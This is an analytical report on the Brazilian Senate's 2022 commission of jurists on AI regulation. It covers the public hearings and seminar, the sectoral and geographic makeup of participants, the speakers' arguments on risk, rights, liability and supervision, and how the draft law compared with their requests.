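# The 2022 public hearings and international seminar of the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

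## Why the commission was created and whom it heard

In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of Brazil's Senate, asked eighteen legal experts to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Their commission, known by its Portuguese acronym CJSUBIA, first heard about 60 Brazilian speakers in twelve panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. It then heard 26 mostly foreign speakers at an international seminar on 9 and 10 June. The jurists approved a draft law on 1 December 2022, and Pacheco used it as the basis of Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. Videos and transcripts of the hearings are public, so anyone can compare the speakers' requests with the draft.

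### A short bill, passed quickly

In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, passed Bill 21/2020, a ten-article text by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck setting out principles for developing and using AI. The deputies considered it under urgency, an exceptional procedure that lets them skip formal requirements and the usual intervals between stages. In *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, a study of who took part in the commission's work, García and Venturini (2024) count three public hearings on the bill before the vote. It was the first AI bill in Latin America to reach a full vote of a chamber.

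Critics objected first to the speed of the process. Brazil had a recent tradition of making internet law slowly and in public. The government consulted the public online in two rounds on the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on rights and duties online. The first round drew more than 800 comments, and the second let people comment on the draft article by article for 45 days. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of some 50 digital-rights organisations, contrasted the four years of debate on that law with the few months given to the AI bill. The lawyer Felipe Palhares (2022) reported in *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação* that critics also made a stronger complaint, that interested parties had no part in the process through hearings or consultations. That is too strong, since there were three hearings, though three is few for a first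 law on the subject.

They also objected to how little the bill required of anyone, for example in its principle of transparency. IRIS, a Brazilian research institute on internet and society, examined that principle in a submission to the commission, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022). The Chamber's text let a person ask for information on three points: whether they were dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, who was operating it, and the general criteria that guided it. The third applied only if trade secrets were respected and there was a potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights. None of the three covered an explanation of a particular decision. In a blog post, IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a researcher at the institute called the bill's thinness deliberate, since fewer rules leave companies freer to steer research and investment. He offers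 no evidence of that motive beyond the text of the bill.

Bismarck explained this thinness differently to the jurists at their first meeting, on 30 March 2022. According to the transcript, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he had chosen not to try to foresee everything AI might involve. He wanted a law of principles that would leave room for Brazilian patents, university research and new wealth. The commission's president saw some merit in this, and told the meeting that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated. So the disagreement was partly about whether a country should write concrete duties while a technology is still young, or state its values first and wait before adding duties.

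### One text out of three bills

Two AI bills were already before the Senate when Bismarck's bill arrived. Senator Styvenson Valentim had filed Bill 5051/2019 in September 2019, with principles close to those recommended that May by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bill 872/2021 also set out principles and ethical guidelines. The Senate had held debates on the 2021 bill, and Palhares reports that some participants asked for a much wider discussion. Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022 and asked it to draft a single substitute bill to replace all three, rather than have the similar bills considered one by one.

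The jurists could only advise the senators, who would decide what to do with their text. If the Senate passed a substitute bill, it would go back to the Chamber of Deputies, which could still choose its own version.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. The rapporteur, who writes and presents the report, was Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília and the IDP, a private law school in the capital. The other sixteen members were Georges Abboud, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Estela Aranha, Bruno Bioni, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Danilo Doneda, Ana Frazão, Clara Iglesias Keller, Juliano Maranhão, Claudia Lima Marques, Filipe Medon, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Wederson Advincula Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Mariana Valente and Miriam Wimmer. Wimmer came from the national data protection authority and Pinheiro from the Senate's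 own staff. Doneda died before the work ended, and his colleagues dedicated their report to him.

The calendar below combines the official record of the Senado Federal (2022) with the commission's own account in the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022).

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Pacheco creates the commission |
| 30 March | First meeting; members approve their rules and work plan, and a term of 120 days begins |
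| 28–29 April, 12–13 May | Public hearings, three panels a day |
| 18 May | Members review the hearings and form five thematic groups |
| 9–10 June | International seminar; the call for written comments closes on 10 June |
| 14 July | The Senate's presidency adds another 120 days |
| 20 October | Ninth formal meeting |
| 1 December | Members approve the report and draft law unanimously |
| 6 December | The commission delivers its report to the Senate's president |

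How much the hearings could have changed depends partly on when drafting began. By the commission's own account, it began on 18 May, once the groups existed. This was after the last hearing, but three weeks before the seminar and before the deadline for written comments.

The other is that members already had views on the subject. Frazão said on 30 March that she had preconceptions and believed her colleagues did too. Several went on to state theirs. Keller warned against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake, and wanted people to be able to contest the use of AI systems. Valente raised outright prohibitions, with facial recognition in policing as her example, as well as a copyright exception for mining databases. Medon rejected any single liability rule for all AI and warned against a law that merely repeated international principles. Members stated these views publicly four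 weeks before the first speaker was heard, so a demand made at the hearings that later appears in the draft law may have had a supporter inside the commission from the start.

### How the hearings worked

The commission chose whom to hear. Mendes gave the members until 8 April to propose experts, and the invitations followed four broad themes: what AI is and how to regulate it, its impacts, rights and duties, and accountability. The programme, the Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, allotted each panel an hour and three quarters and one or two moderators from the commission. A panel of five therefore had 21 minutes per person, including questions.

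The April sessions took place entirely online, according to the Senado Federal's agenda for the first day, *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2022), and its *Resultado 3ª Reunião, Ordinária* (2022) for the second. In May some participants came to the Senate and others joined by video. TV Senado, the Senate's broadcaster, streamed the hearings and the seminar on YouTube. García and Venturini found 3,454 views for the first day of hearings, 1,226 for the last, and fewer than 900 for each day of the seminar.

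Some people listed on the programme did not speak. For Panel 5, which covered public security among other subjects, the programme listed Mariah Rafaela Silva of the Fluminense Federal University and Panóptico, a project that tracks facial recognition in Brazil. The final report's list for that panel does not include her and instead has Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban, the banks' federation. Invitees from the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN's trade and development body are also missing.

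The June seminar used the same format, with seven panels over two days. The commission also took written comments from anyone by email. It first set the deadline at 13 May, then moved it to 10 June.

### Who spoke and who wrote

García and Venturini work at Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation. They built a database from the Senate's web page of hearing documents and the list of written comments in the final report. Senate staff had sorted the comments, but not the speakers, into government, academia, private sector, civil society and individuals. García and Venturini sorted the speakers themselves by published affiliation. They located each speaker by the institution's address, not by where the person lived or came from.

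| Sector | Hearings | Seminar | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 11 (42%) | 13 (12%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 5 (19%) | 37 (35%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 6 (23%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 4 (15%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 (29%) |
| All entries | 63 | 26 | 105 |

The totals are a little higher than the number of people and documents. The authors count 61 speakers and 103 comments, but where someone represented two sectors, such as a university and an NGO, they entered both, and the percentages are shares of entries. (The final report has 60 speakers and 102 comments. The odd speaker is in panel 12, where the study has seven people and the report names six.)

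This double counting was probably incomplete. The final report lists at least six speakers with affiliations in two sectors, including Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes (a state university and a law firm), Renato Leite Monteiro (Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter) and Yamaji (the banks' federation and a business school). Yet double counting added only two entries for the hearings. Most such people must have been counted under one sector, either by choice or because the web page used for the count gave only one. Either way, academia and business overlap more than the percentages suggest.

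The contrast between the first and last columns is more robust. Academics were the largest group among those the commission invited, but business was the largest when anyone could write in. Associations sent 32 of the 37 private-sector entries, representing banks, insurers, software firms, telecoms and health companies. García and Venturini attribute business's lead to money and staff, which seems right, although they had no data on either. Trade unions sent nothing. Of the 19 civil-society entries, only four came from groups with an agenda wider than technology, among them an association of Black jurists and the consumer institute Idec. The private share may be too low, because most of the 30 "individuals" were linked to an institution, and Senate staff never explained how they had assigned that label.

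Academics were the largest group at the hearings, but they came from a narrow range of disciplines. Most were lawyers, and 28 of the 37 academic entries across the hearings and the seminar were specialists in innovation, technology and communications. The authors suggest that the commission prioritized "expert" views. They also credit it with some willingness to listen, since the state took so few places for itself. By contrast, officials made up 42% of those present at the first meeting, in 2021, of the committee that oversees the government's AI strategy.

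The geographic range was even narrower. Of the 50 hearing entries that could be placed in a Brazilian location, 40 were in São Paulo (20), Brasília (10) or Rio de Janeiro (10). The whole Northeast had three, two in Recife and one in Maceió, and the Amazon had one, in Manaus.

Venturini had herself spoken in panel 7, on bias and discrimination, according to the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 4ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022). Her participation matters little for the counts, because the lists behind them are public, but it matters more for the interpretation, where the authors argue that organisations like their own need more support to take part.

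### The dispute over representation

Complaints about the commission's make-up began in the month it was created. Member organisations of the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede addressed an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, to Pacheco, Cueva and Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur of the three bills in the Senate. The letter, backed by more than 50 organisations, welcomed the commission but criticised its lack of diversity. Its best-known point was that the eighteen jurists included no Black or Indigenous people. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) reports that civil-society groups also criticised the regional balance and the absence of people whose interests AI products affect. The Senate's rules allowed only people with legal training to sit on such a commission, which explains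 why it had no engineers but not why it had no Black lawyers.

The IRIS post describes the hearings as a response to the protest, and García and Venturini repeat this, citing the post. Its author had spoken in panel 3 and belonged to organisations in the coalition, so he was close to the events but not neutral. The dates are consistent with his account, since the letter went out in February and the commission adopted its plan for hearings on 30 March. But at that meeting members justified the hearings mainly by the example of the Marco Civil and the data protection law, and given those precedents the commission might well have held hearings anyway. The protest could have affected who was invited more than whether hearings were held, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

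In their final report, the jurists wrote that the hearings had brought in speakers from different regions and "of multiple racial and gender identities", but they gave no figures. García and Venturini could not check the claim about race and gender because the Senate had recorded neither, and they declined to guess from names. The only available figure comes from the IRIS post, whose author wrote that 25% of the 60 speakers were Black, a share he called low but a substantial advance. He did not explain how he had counted. The report is accurate about regions in that each of Brazil's five regions had at least one speaker, but four fifths of the entries the study could locate came from three cities.

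In Ação Educativa's view, the wider list of speakers only partly solved the problem of representation. The same eighteen people still wrote the text, and civil-society groups later criticised them for leaving out recommendations such as a ban on facial recognition.

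## What the Brazilian speakers argued in April and May

The speakers argued about Bill 21/2020. Some wanted to keep its approach and improve its wording, and others wanted the commission to start again with duties that an authority could enforce. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 28 April contain the full speeches of the first day's fifteen speakers. Mendes, the rapporteur, summarized all four days using the recordings, the transcripts and her colleagues' notes. She presented her summary on 18 May at a 23-minute meeting, which has its own transcript, the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). The summary is a good guide to the subjects, but it reports more agreement than the first day's speeches support.

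### Innovation and degrees of risk

Fabro Steibel, who directs the Rio research institute ITS, feared that a law focused on danger would also restrict harmless machines. A farm vehicle that checks whether the soil is damp enough for sowing drives itself, but it has little in common with a driverless car in traffic. A camera that picks out sick cattle uses facial recognition. If the law put heavy obligations on all facial recognition, he argued, Brazil would buy these tools instead of making them. He wanted a scale, with forbidden uses at one end, uses worth encouraging at the other, and high-risk uses that need certification in between. He took the idea from the European Commission's proposed AI law, but thought Brazil should decide what belonged at each level.

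Loren Spíndola of Abes, the software companies' association, agreed with him about risk but wanted less legislation. She asked for principles and guidelines, with rules on particular uses only "if and when necessary". She said nobody could predict how the technology would develop even a month ahead, and that companies selling the same system worldwide struggle with different laws in each country. She added that Brazil's sector regulators were already at work, and gave the example of Linda, a tool that analyses infrared images for signs of breast cancer, which the health regulator Anvisa had put through long tests.

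Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, answered with the example of an American cancer programme whose makers had fed it hypothetical cases from doctors at one leading hospital. A woman she knew had her breasts removed on the programme's advice, and the operation later proved unnecessary. Aranha asked what criteria an agency uses to approve such a system, and whether each agency should invent its own. Spíndola called the American case irresponsible and replied that Anvisa had authorised Linda only with a doctor making the decision, which addressed safety but explained little about the criteria. Linda was also a slightly awkward example for Spíndola, since she had said that several municipalities were using it while it was still in the final stage of registration.

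Three business speakers agreed on grading AI systems by risk but disagreed about how much law should follow from it. Ana Paula Bialer, a technology lawyer, objected to lists of high-risk sectors or technologies because they ignore what a company has done to reduce the risk. P&D Brasil, an association of manufacturers that invest heavily in research, was more open to binding law. Its legal adviser, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, said on 29 April that risk should depend on a system's purpose, and he cited Steibel's farm vehicle (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). He also wanted the law itself to define the sanctions, because manufacturers needed stable rules. Samanta Oliveira, speaking for ABO2O, an association of online businesses, accepted criteria for high and even unacceptable risk, provided they took account of how people use a system.

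### Whether everyone wanted regulation

Mendes told the commission on 18 May that all the speakers on the opening panels had stressed the need to regulate AI to reduce its risks. That description fits Spíndola, Bialer and Caroline Tauk least well. Tauk, a federal judge, had helped Bismarck write Bill 21/2020 and defended most of it.

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Tauk said that AI systems differ too much for a bill of ten or fifteen articles to regulate them. The European proposal ran to more than a hundred pages after three years of discussion. She argued that with a few months and a commission of lawyers, the best Brazil could do was a law of principles that left the competent body in each sector to write the detailed rules. She also warned that disputes would end up in court, where 18,000 judges would each decide what any loosely worded provision meant. This worry is fair,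 but it counts against a law of principles at least as much as against a law of duties.

Bialer wanted to begin with codes of conduct and certification, and to add binding rules only if self-regulation failed. Neither she nor Tauk opposed all legislation, and Spíndola said the industry could not meet the challenges alone. Mendes's statement is therefore defensible if "regulation" includes a law that sets out principles, with sector-specific rules under it.

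She went further in the Senado Federal transcript, finding a consensus of sorts across all twelve panels that the law should turn principles into concrete procedures and rules. But three of the first day's fifteen speakers had advised against doing that in the new law. Commission member Wederson Siqueira had remarked that same afternoon on the "antagonism" between those who wanted firmer rules and those who wanted more freedom to innovate. No member corrected her summary at the meeting, and Cueva praised its precision.

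### Duties before any harm

On panel 6, Maria Cecília Oliveira, of the research association Data Privacy Brasil, pointed out that none of the three bills before the Senate had a procedure for assessing risk. In her account of the panel, Mendes added that the law should consider requiring an assessment of a system's impact on people's rights before it reaches the market. Paulo Rená, who spoke for IRIS on the first day, had found it odd that the Chamber's text would require the government to analyse the impact of new AI rules but would not require developers to analyse the impact of AI.

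Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper in São Paulo, gave the fullest argument for concrete duties. Researchers had already documented cases of AI restricting fundamental rights, so he thought Brazil was late and that principles were necessary but not sufficient. He wanted the law to require companies to take steps such as testing and reporting, not to guarantee results, because a company cannot promise that a system whose outputs are unpredictable by design will never err. In online advertising, for example, the law could require periodic reports on the kinds of algorithmic targeting on offer, without asking for source code. Driverless cars might need a licence before they could operate. But Hartmann opposed regulating AI under the precautionary principle, which allows restrictions before there is proof of danger. He thought it could restrict companies unpredictably and disproportionately,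 and would keep it for threats to large ecosystems.

Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI at the Catholic university PUC-SP, pointed out that a system changes as new data come in, so it can pass a check before launch and stop complying soon after. Tainá Junquilho, of the University of Brasília and the IDP, concluded that impact reports had to be continuous. For her doctorate she had surveyed more than a thousand articles on AI ethics and interviewed eleven people who work on or study AI. Brazilian developers had told her they felt exposed to future liability because the rules were unclear. Eleven interviews is a small sample, but the finding is useful because it contrasts with the usual objection that rules frighten developers away.

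### Racism and enforcement

Panel 7, on 12 May, covered bias and discrimination. The Senado Federal record lists Tarcízio Silva, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation; Silvio Almeida of the Instituto Luiz Gama; Jamila Venturini; and Denise Carvalho, who stood in for Fernanda Carrera of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Silva, the only one of the four Mendes cited by name, wanted lawmakers to look beyond principles to how they would be enforced. He also wanted the law to include anti-racism explicitly, along with protection for people who face several kinds of discrimination at once.

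As Mendes reported it, the reasoning behind this was that a machine learning system learns from past examples, so where past decisions were racist, a system that learns well will repeat them. The danger is greater when the state uses such systems to inspect, to penalise or to select people for public programmes.

Rená had already proposed similar wording on 28 April. Brazil had just brought into force an inter-American convention against racism, and he wanted the AI law to use its definitions and to require the removal of biases that cause racial inequality. Bill 21/2020 referred only to mitigating discrimination. He argued that putting the commitment in the law would shift the discussion from whether to have it to how to carry it out. His example of bias was policing software that learns from prison records and sends more officers to the places where police already made most arrests.

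Kaufman thought it pointless to demand the removal of all discrimination, since the alternative to a biased system is a human decision, which she said is thoroughly biased too. Edson Prestes, a computer scientist who helped draft UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, replied that you can at least ask a person for reasons, and that there are mathematical methods for reducing bias. Kaufman's comparison is the right way to judge whether a system makes matters worse, but it is a poor reason to leave out a duty to look for bias. She did not use it that way, and wanted auditors to examine the training data.

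### What to regulate, and when

Besides his scale of risk, Steibel proposed that an article of the law define AI in general terms and an annex list the techniques the law covered, such as machine learning, as the European proposal did. The law would not apply to other techniques until someone added them to the list, which would protect new and low-risk work. He thought Brazil should draw up its own list because its software industry is unusual, particularly in its use of open-source programs.

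Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, questioned how the law should define what it regulates. He asked whether regulating a driverless car would mean regulating the vehicle and its electronics, the software that interprets the camera images, the voice commands, or the car's behaviour in traffic. He warned that a narrow definition would leave dangerous gaps. When Keller asked whether the law should cover only machine learning, Almeida said he would rather start with the effects of systems than with the technology. Ig Bittencourt, of the Federal University of Alagoas, described a case that a law limited to machine learning would not cover. Decades ago, a system that used only rules written by people gave a diabetic patient the wrong dose of insulin, and the patient died.

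The insulin case does not defeat Steibel's proposal, because an annex could include rule-based systems of that kind. His own example of the cattle camera is a bigger problem, because the same technique is harmless on a farm and possibly dangerous on a street, and a list of techniques cannot distinguish the two uses. His scale of risk would have to distinguish them, so the annex would add little, and harmful systems that use unlisted techniques could fall outside the law.

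Almeida also asked whether this was the right moment to legislate. He had helped coordinate the Marco Civil, and the speed of the AI bill worried him because a law made too early can shape later choices and make it harder to respond to new technology. But he did not want to leave companies to regulate themselves in the meantime. He compared AI to medicines, which manufacturers may not sell until they have satisfied a regulator.

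Spíndola, Rená and Kaufman, who otherwise had little in common, all asked that the public be able to comment on the commission's text. Kaufman also urged the Senate not to repeat the Chamber's urgency. Alves replied to Rená that the commission's work would end with its draft, and that the ordinary legislative process would then allow amendments and suggestions.

### Bans and unexplainable systems

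Prestes accepted grading AI systems by risk but thought the law should ban those that manipulate people, especially children, and those that decide who lives or dies. He included both autonomous weapons and hospital software that decides whether a patient gets an intensive-care bed in the second group. José Renato Laranjeira, who spoke for the internet policy research group Lapin and for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, wanted to ban predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring by the state or by companies, and emotion recognition, which he said had no adequate scientific basis.

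Rená argued against police facial recognition on the grounds that the technology had proved racist and that Bill 21/2020 put no limit on AI in public security. Hartmann added that a study of several Latin American countries had found public bodies justifying facial recognition by the clause that exempts public security from data protection law, even though such a clause only lifts the ordinary rules and does not authorize the technology. Brazil's LGPD has a similar exemption, and Mendes also pointed out this gap in her summary.

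No one defended police facial recognition on 28 April. Panel 5, the next day, might have tested the case, since public security was first among its subjects. The Senado Federal's *Resultado da 3ª Reunião Ordinária Remota da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists speakers from a children's institute, the banks' federation, an association of technology firms, the industry confederation and an industrial development agency, but none from a police force. The commission had also invited a researcher on facial recognition, who did not appear. According to Mendes, panel 6 then agreed that certain uses "need to be or could be" banned, including police facial recognition and machines that decide on life or death. That wording covers two rather different positions, and the panel reached its agreement without any contribution from the police.

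Rená also wanted a broader ban, under which a company could not offer a tool if it was unable to explain why the tool discriminates. His example was Twitter, which he said could not explain why its photo-cropping tool cut out Barack Obama. Kaufman considered some opacity unavoidable in deep learning, the technique behind most current systems. In the most harmful cases she knew of, the problems came from the data and the developers' choice of variables. She wanted the law to focus on these because auditors can check them. Bialer feared that detailed explanations would expose trade secrets and help people get round systems that protect others. Prestes, who had chaired work on an international standard, suggested levels of transparency, with different information for auditors and ordinary users. His proposal could satisfy Bialer and perhaps Kaufman, but Rená's rule would take many deep-learning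 products off the market.

### Who pays for damage

Under Bill 21/2020, a person harmed by an AI system would normally have had to prove fault. Rená called the bill's liability rules harmful, and also confused because they referred to the consumer code and the LGPD without making clear when each applied. He argued that nobody has to work in AI, and that those who choose to innovate should take responsibility for their mistakes. Otherwise, he said, the people they harm bear the losses, and in Brazil those people are often already vulnerable. He wanted to make companies strictly liable to the victim and let them recover the money from one another afterwards according to fault.

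Panel 10, on 13 May, dealt only with liability. The Senado Federal programme listed Anderson Schreiber, Caitlin Mulholland, Bruno Miragem, Nelson Rosenvald and Gisela Sampaio. Mendes reported that specialists firmly criticised the fault rule, but she did not say which ones. She also reported that it was an open question whether AI needed its own liability rules or existing law was enough.

Speakers cited a European Parliament resolution of 20 October 2020 as a model. As Kaufman described it, the Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest, so even the company behind a low-risk system would have to show that it had not been at fault. She suggested examining this approach but did not urge Brazil to copy it. Camargo, speaking for the manufacturers, cited the same resolution but said only that low-risk systems came under fault-based liability,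 leaving out the presumption of fault. That presumption matters greatly to victims, because an outsider can seldom prove what went wrong inside a system that its own developers may not fully understand.

Hartmann proposed a bargain, which he credited to the academic literature. A company that agreed to follow specific good practices and let a regulator verify them would be liable only if a court found it at fault. A company that declined would remain strictly liable. Medon asked whether this should apply to consumers too, and Hartmann said it should, with the new law overriding the consumer code in some respects. This would give companies a strong reason to accept inspection, but consumers would lose some of their existing protection.

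### One authority or many

The speakers divided differently over who should supervise AI. Kaufman, who wanted audits and a right to contest decisions, joined Bialer and Tauk in preferring the existing sector agencies. Camargo, speaking for the manufacturers, was closer to Laranjeira and wanted a central body to set the basic rules and coordinate the agencies.

Hartmann made the strongest case for a new, independent agency. He said that AI cuts across markets and requires unusual expertise, and that a specialised agency could also advise other regulators. Laranjeira worried about agencies contradicting one another. He wanted a central coordinator with a council from different sectors and disciplines, and thought the data protection authority might serve as coordinator if Congress changed its structure and legal status. Junquilho also favoured a body with members from several sectors, and would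 have let it classify risks.

Kaufman argued for the sector agencies on the grounds that a regulator must understand both AI and the field in which people use it. A health or telecoms agency already knows its field and needs only a basic grasp of AI. Almeida did not believe the Brazilian state would fund another agency and staff it with specialists whom companies were also trying to hire. The data protection authority had struggled to get started. His objection is realistic, but a shortage of specialists would also hurt the sector model, because every agency would need some of them.

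Luca Belli, of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas in Rio, cited China, which has a coordinating body to keep sector regulators from contradicting each other and tests policies in 23 local pilot zones before using them more widely. He was open to a dedicated Brazilian agency if it employed data scientists and paid them enough to stop Google and Facebook from hiring them away. Kaufman answered that China's political system made it a poor reference. On 13 May, panel 11 discussed supervision again, debating what kind of body should do it and what powers that body should have. Mendes did not attribute positions to the panel's speakers, but she concluded, in the Senado Federal transcript, that even a decentralised system would need some means of coordination, which none of the bills provided.

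### Data mining, children and health

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of works. It usually involves copying the works, which raises copyright questions. On panel 4, a professor argued that research now depends on mining and that people who do it in Brazil are often at the edge of the law. He appears in the transcript of 18 May as Alan dos Santos, but he must be Allan Rocha de Souza, the copyright scholar on that panel. He also said that the countries that permit mining tend to be the ones that innovate. That alone doesn't show that permitting mining leads to innovation, since countries with strong technology industries may be the ones that pass such laws.

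Mendes added the condition that mining should not affect the normal enjoyment of works or the pay of authors and artists. She did not say who had raised this point. The panel heard much less of the authors' side than of the researchers' side, because its other speakers came from business associations and a hospital, and no organisation of authors or artists took part. Valente, one of the two moderators, had favoured a copyright exception for mining since the first meeting.

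Pedro Hartung, of the children's institute Alana, spoke on panel 5 about a generation whose childhood is already recorded online. He wanted the law to keep people's childhood choices from affecting how systems treat them or steer their behaviour later in life. Children make up a third of the world's internet users, he said, so any technology law should put them at its centre rather than treat them only as a special case.

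Rogéria Cruz, legal director of the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, presented the World Health Organization's six principles for AI in health. They cover human autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, responsibility, fairness, and systems that are responsive and sustainable. Mendes's summary does not record how Cruz would have turned them into legal duties.

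## What the draft law took from the hearings and what it left out

After the last hearing, the commission divided the drafting among five groups. Clara Iglesias Keller's group covered concepts and principles, Miriam Wimmer's covered rights and governance, Bruno Bioni's covered risk categories and impact assessment, Mariana Valente's covered innovation, and Danilo Doneda's covered supervision. Each group proposed chapters, which the members combined into a single text of 45 articles. The Senado Federal's final report lists eleven internal meetings between 11 June and 24 November 2022.

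Most of the discussion took place at those meetings. On 6 December Cueva said that members had voiced their opinions intensely in private and very little in public, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Readers can therefore compare the speeches with the draft law's final articles, but they cannot follow the debate in between.

The members voted on 1 December at a 49-minute public meeting, most of which Mendes spent presenting the draft by video from Germany. Cueva asked for comments, nobody offered any, and the members approved the report. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes then said that there had been no dissent and that nobody had expected unanimity. Five days later Thiago Sombra, another member, described the text as a compromise among very different people. The vote therefore shows that all the members could accept the draft, but not that they agreed with every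 article.

The commission released the text only after delivering it to Pacheco on 6 December. Several speakers had asked for public comment on it, which was now up to Congress. The full report is on pages 4 to 915 of supplement B to the Senate's official journal, the *Diário do Senado Federal*, no. 204 of 2022, according to the Senado Federal record.

### Requests and results

A similarity between a speech and an article of the draft law is weak evidence by itself that the speech influenced it, because the commission had chosen its subjects before it heard anyone. The work plan that members approved on 30 March already listed degrees of risk, unacceptable risks, explanation, human intervention, impact assessments, liability, sandboxes and data mining. The hearings could still have affected which rule the commission chose on each subject.

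The best evidence of what the draft law took from the hearings is what the commission itself credited. Mendes named some sources when she presented the draft on 1 December, and the commission named others in its statement of reasons, the explanatory letter at the front of the final report. Where the last column of the table reads "none", the only evidence is a resemblance.

| Subject | What speakers wanted | What the draft law provides | Source the commission credited |
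|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Steibel: an annex of techniques; Almeida: start from effects; Yamaji: leave out old banking software | Machine learning and systems based on logic or coded knowledge; no annex (art. 4) | Mendes: other laws and proposals, international documents, discussion with experts |
| Rights | Hartmann and Laranjeira: combine rights with degrees of risk | Six rights for anyone an AI system affects (arts. 5–12) | None |
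| Racism | Rená: use the inter-American convention's definitions | Direct and indirect discrimination, defined from that convention (arts. 4 and 12) | The convention |
| Impact assessment | Oliveira: before launch; Junquilho: continuous | Both, for high-risk systems (arts. 22–26) | American and European practice and proposals |
| Liability | Panel 10: keep it out of this law | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest (art. 27) | None |
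| Supervision | Most: sector agencies, with some coordination | A central authority that the executive names, working with the agencies (arts. 32–34) | Mendes: hearings and written comments |
| Sandboxes | Belli: described China's local trials | Supervised trials under temporarily adapted rules (arts. 38–41) | None |
| Data mining | Souza: legal security for researchers | A copyright exception with conditions (art. 42) | "Various actors" who wrote to the commission |

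The definition would cover Bittencourt's insulin program, which ran on rules that people had written. Yamaji, of the banks' federation, had worried that a broad concept would create uncertainty about systems that banks had used for years without calling them AI, and the definition does less to address that concern.

### Rights and impact assessments

The six rights are to know in advance that one is dealing with AI, to get an explanation, to contest a decision, to have a human take part, to be free from discrimination, and to have one's privacy protected. Explanations must be free, understandable, and provided within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases. Bill 21/2020 had offered only general criteria. The rights apply whatever a system's risk category, but people can contest a decision or ask for human review only if the decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on them.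 A company can refuse human review if it proves that such review is impossible, but it must then re-examine the decision in another effective way.

Mendes said that the draft's principles reflected concerns from the hearings, the seminar and the written comments, but she did not say the same about the rights. At the commission's first meeting, Keller had asked for a right to contest the use of AI, so the idea had support inside the commission before Hartmann or Laranjeira spoke.

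The match with Rená's request on racism is more specific, since the commission used the treaty he had named. But that treaty had just gained the rank of a constitutional amendment, and a group of Brazilian jurists would almost certainly have known about it without him. Rená also wrote IRIS's written comment with five others, so if he did persuade the commission, it may have been through that comment rather than his speech. The drafters did not go as far as he and Tarcízio Silva wanted. The statement of reasons calls racism a central inequality in Brazil, but the word does not appear in the 45 articles. The draft forbids systems that may discriminate and requires those responsible for high-risk systems to "mitigate and prevent" bias.

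The draft's rules on impact assessment are close to what several speakers had described. Providers, meaning those who develop systems for the market or for their own services, must classify every system by risk before launch. Systems with uses the draft lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents the risks to people's rights and the measures taken against those risks. The assessment continues throughout the system's life, and its conclusions, excluding trade secrets, go into a public database. Rodolfo Avelino, a speaker from Insper, had wanted systems to be evaluated and approved before use. The draft only requires companies to send their assessments to the authority, which can reclassify a system but does not approve it before use.

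The commission credited this chapter to American and European models. Civil society also contributed outside the hearings. Two researchers from Data Privacy Brasil, whose colleagues had spoken on panels 6 and 11, helped Bioni's group with its research.

### Liability against the specialists' advice

Panel 10 is the clearest case of the commission rejecting advice. The final report names the critics whom Mendes had left anonymous in May. Asked whether the bill should deal with liability, Anderson Schreiber answered "de jeito nenhum" ("no way"). Caitlin Mulholland thought doing so would be harmful, and Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes called it reckless. They argued that Brazilian law already had adequate rules and that AI systems were too varied for one regime. Mulholland also thought it premature to tie liability to degrees of risk. Guedes liked that idea but thought Brazil was not ready for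 it.

The draft ties liability to risk anyway. Providers and operators must pay for damage from high-risk or forbidden systems even if they were not at fault. For other systems, they must pay unless they prove that they were not at fault. Operators are those who use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The rule resembles the European Parliament's 2020 model, which Kaufman and Camargo had cited, and fits the view Medon had stated at the first meeting. Mendes did not credit anyone for it, and the statement of reasons describes the rule without answering the panel's objection.

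Cueva told the members on 1 December that the draft reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions they had gathered. That is hard to accept on liability, because the draft has no compulsory insurance or compensation fund, which all four panellists had favoured in principle. The panel may have influenced what the commission removed, since its speakers also attacked Bill 21/2020's ordinary fault rule and the jurists dropped it.

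The draft also left out two other proposals. Rená wanted victims to be able to claim full damages from any company involved, but the draft makes each company pay according to its part in the damage. Consumers keep the stronger joint liability of the consumer code. That also rules out the bargain Hartmann had proposed for companies with verified good practices. The authority can treat joining a code of good practice only as a sign of good faith when it decides on penalties. Fines can reach 50 million reais per infraction, and for companies they are also capped at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil.

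### Supervision and data mining

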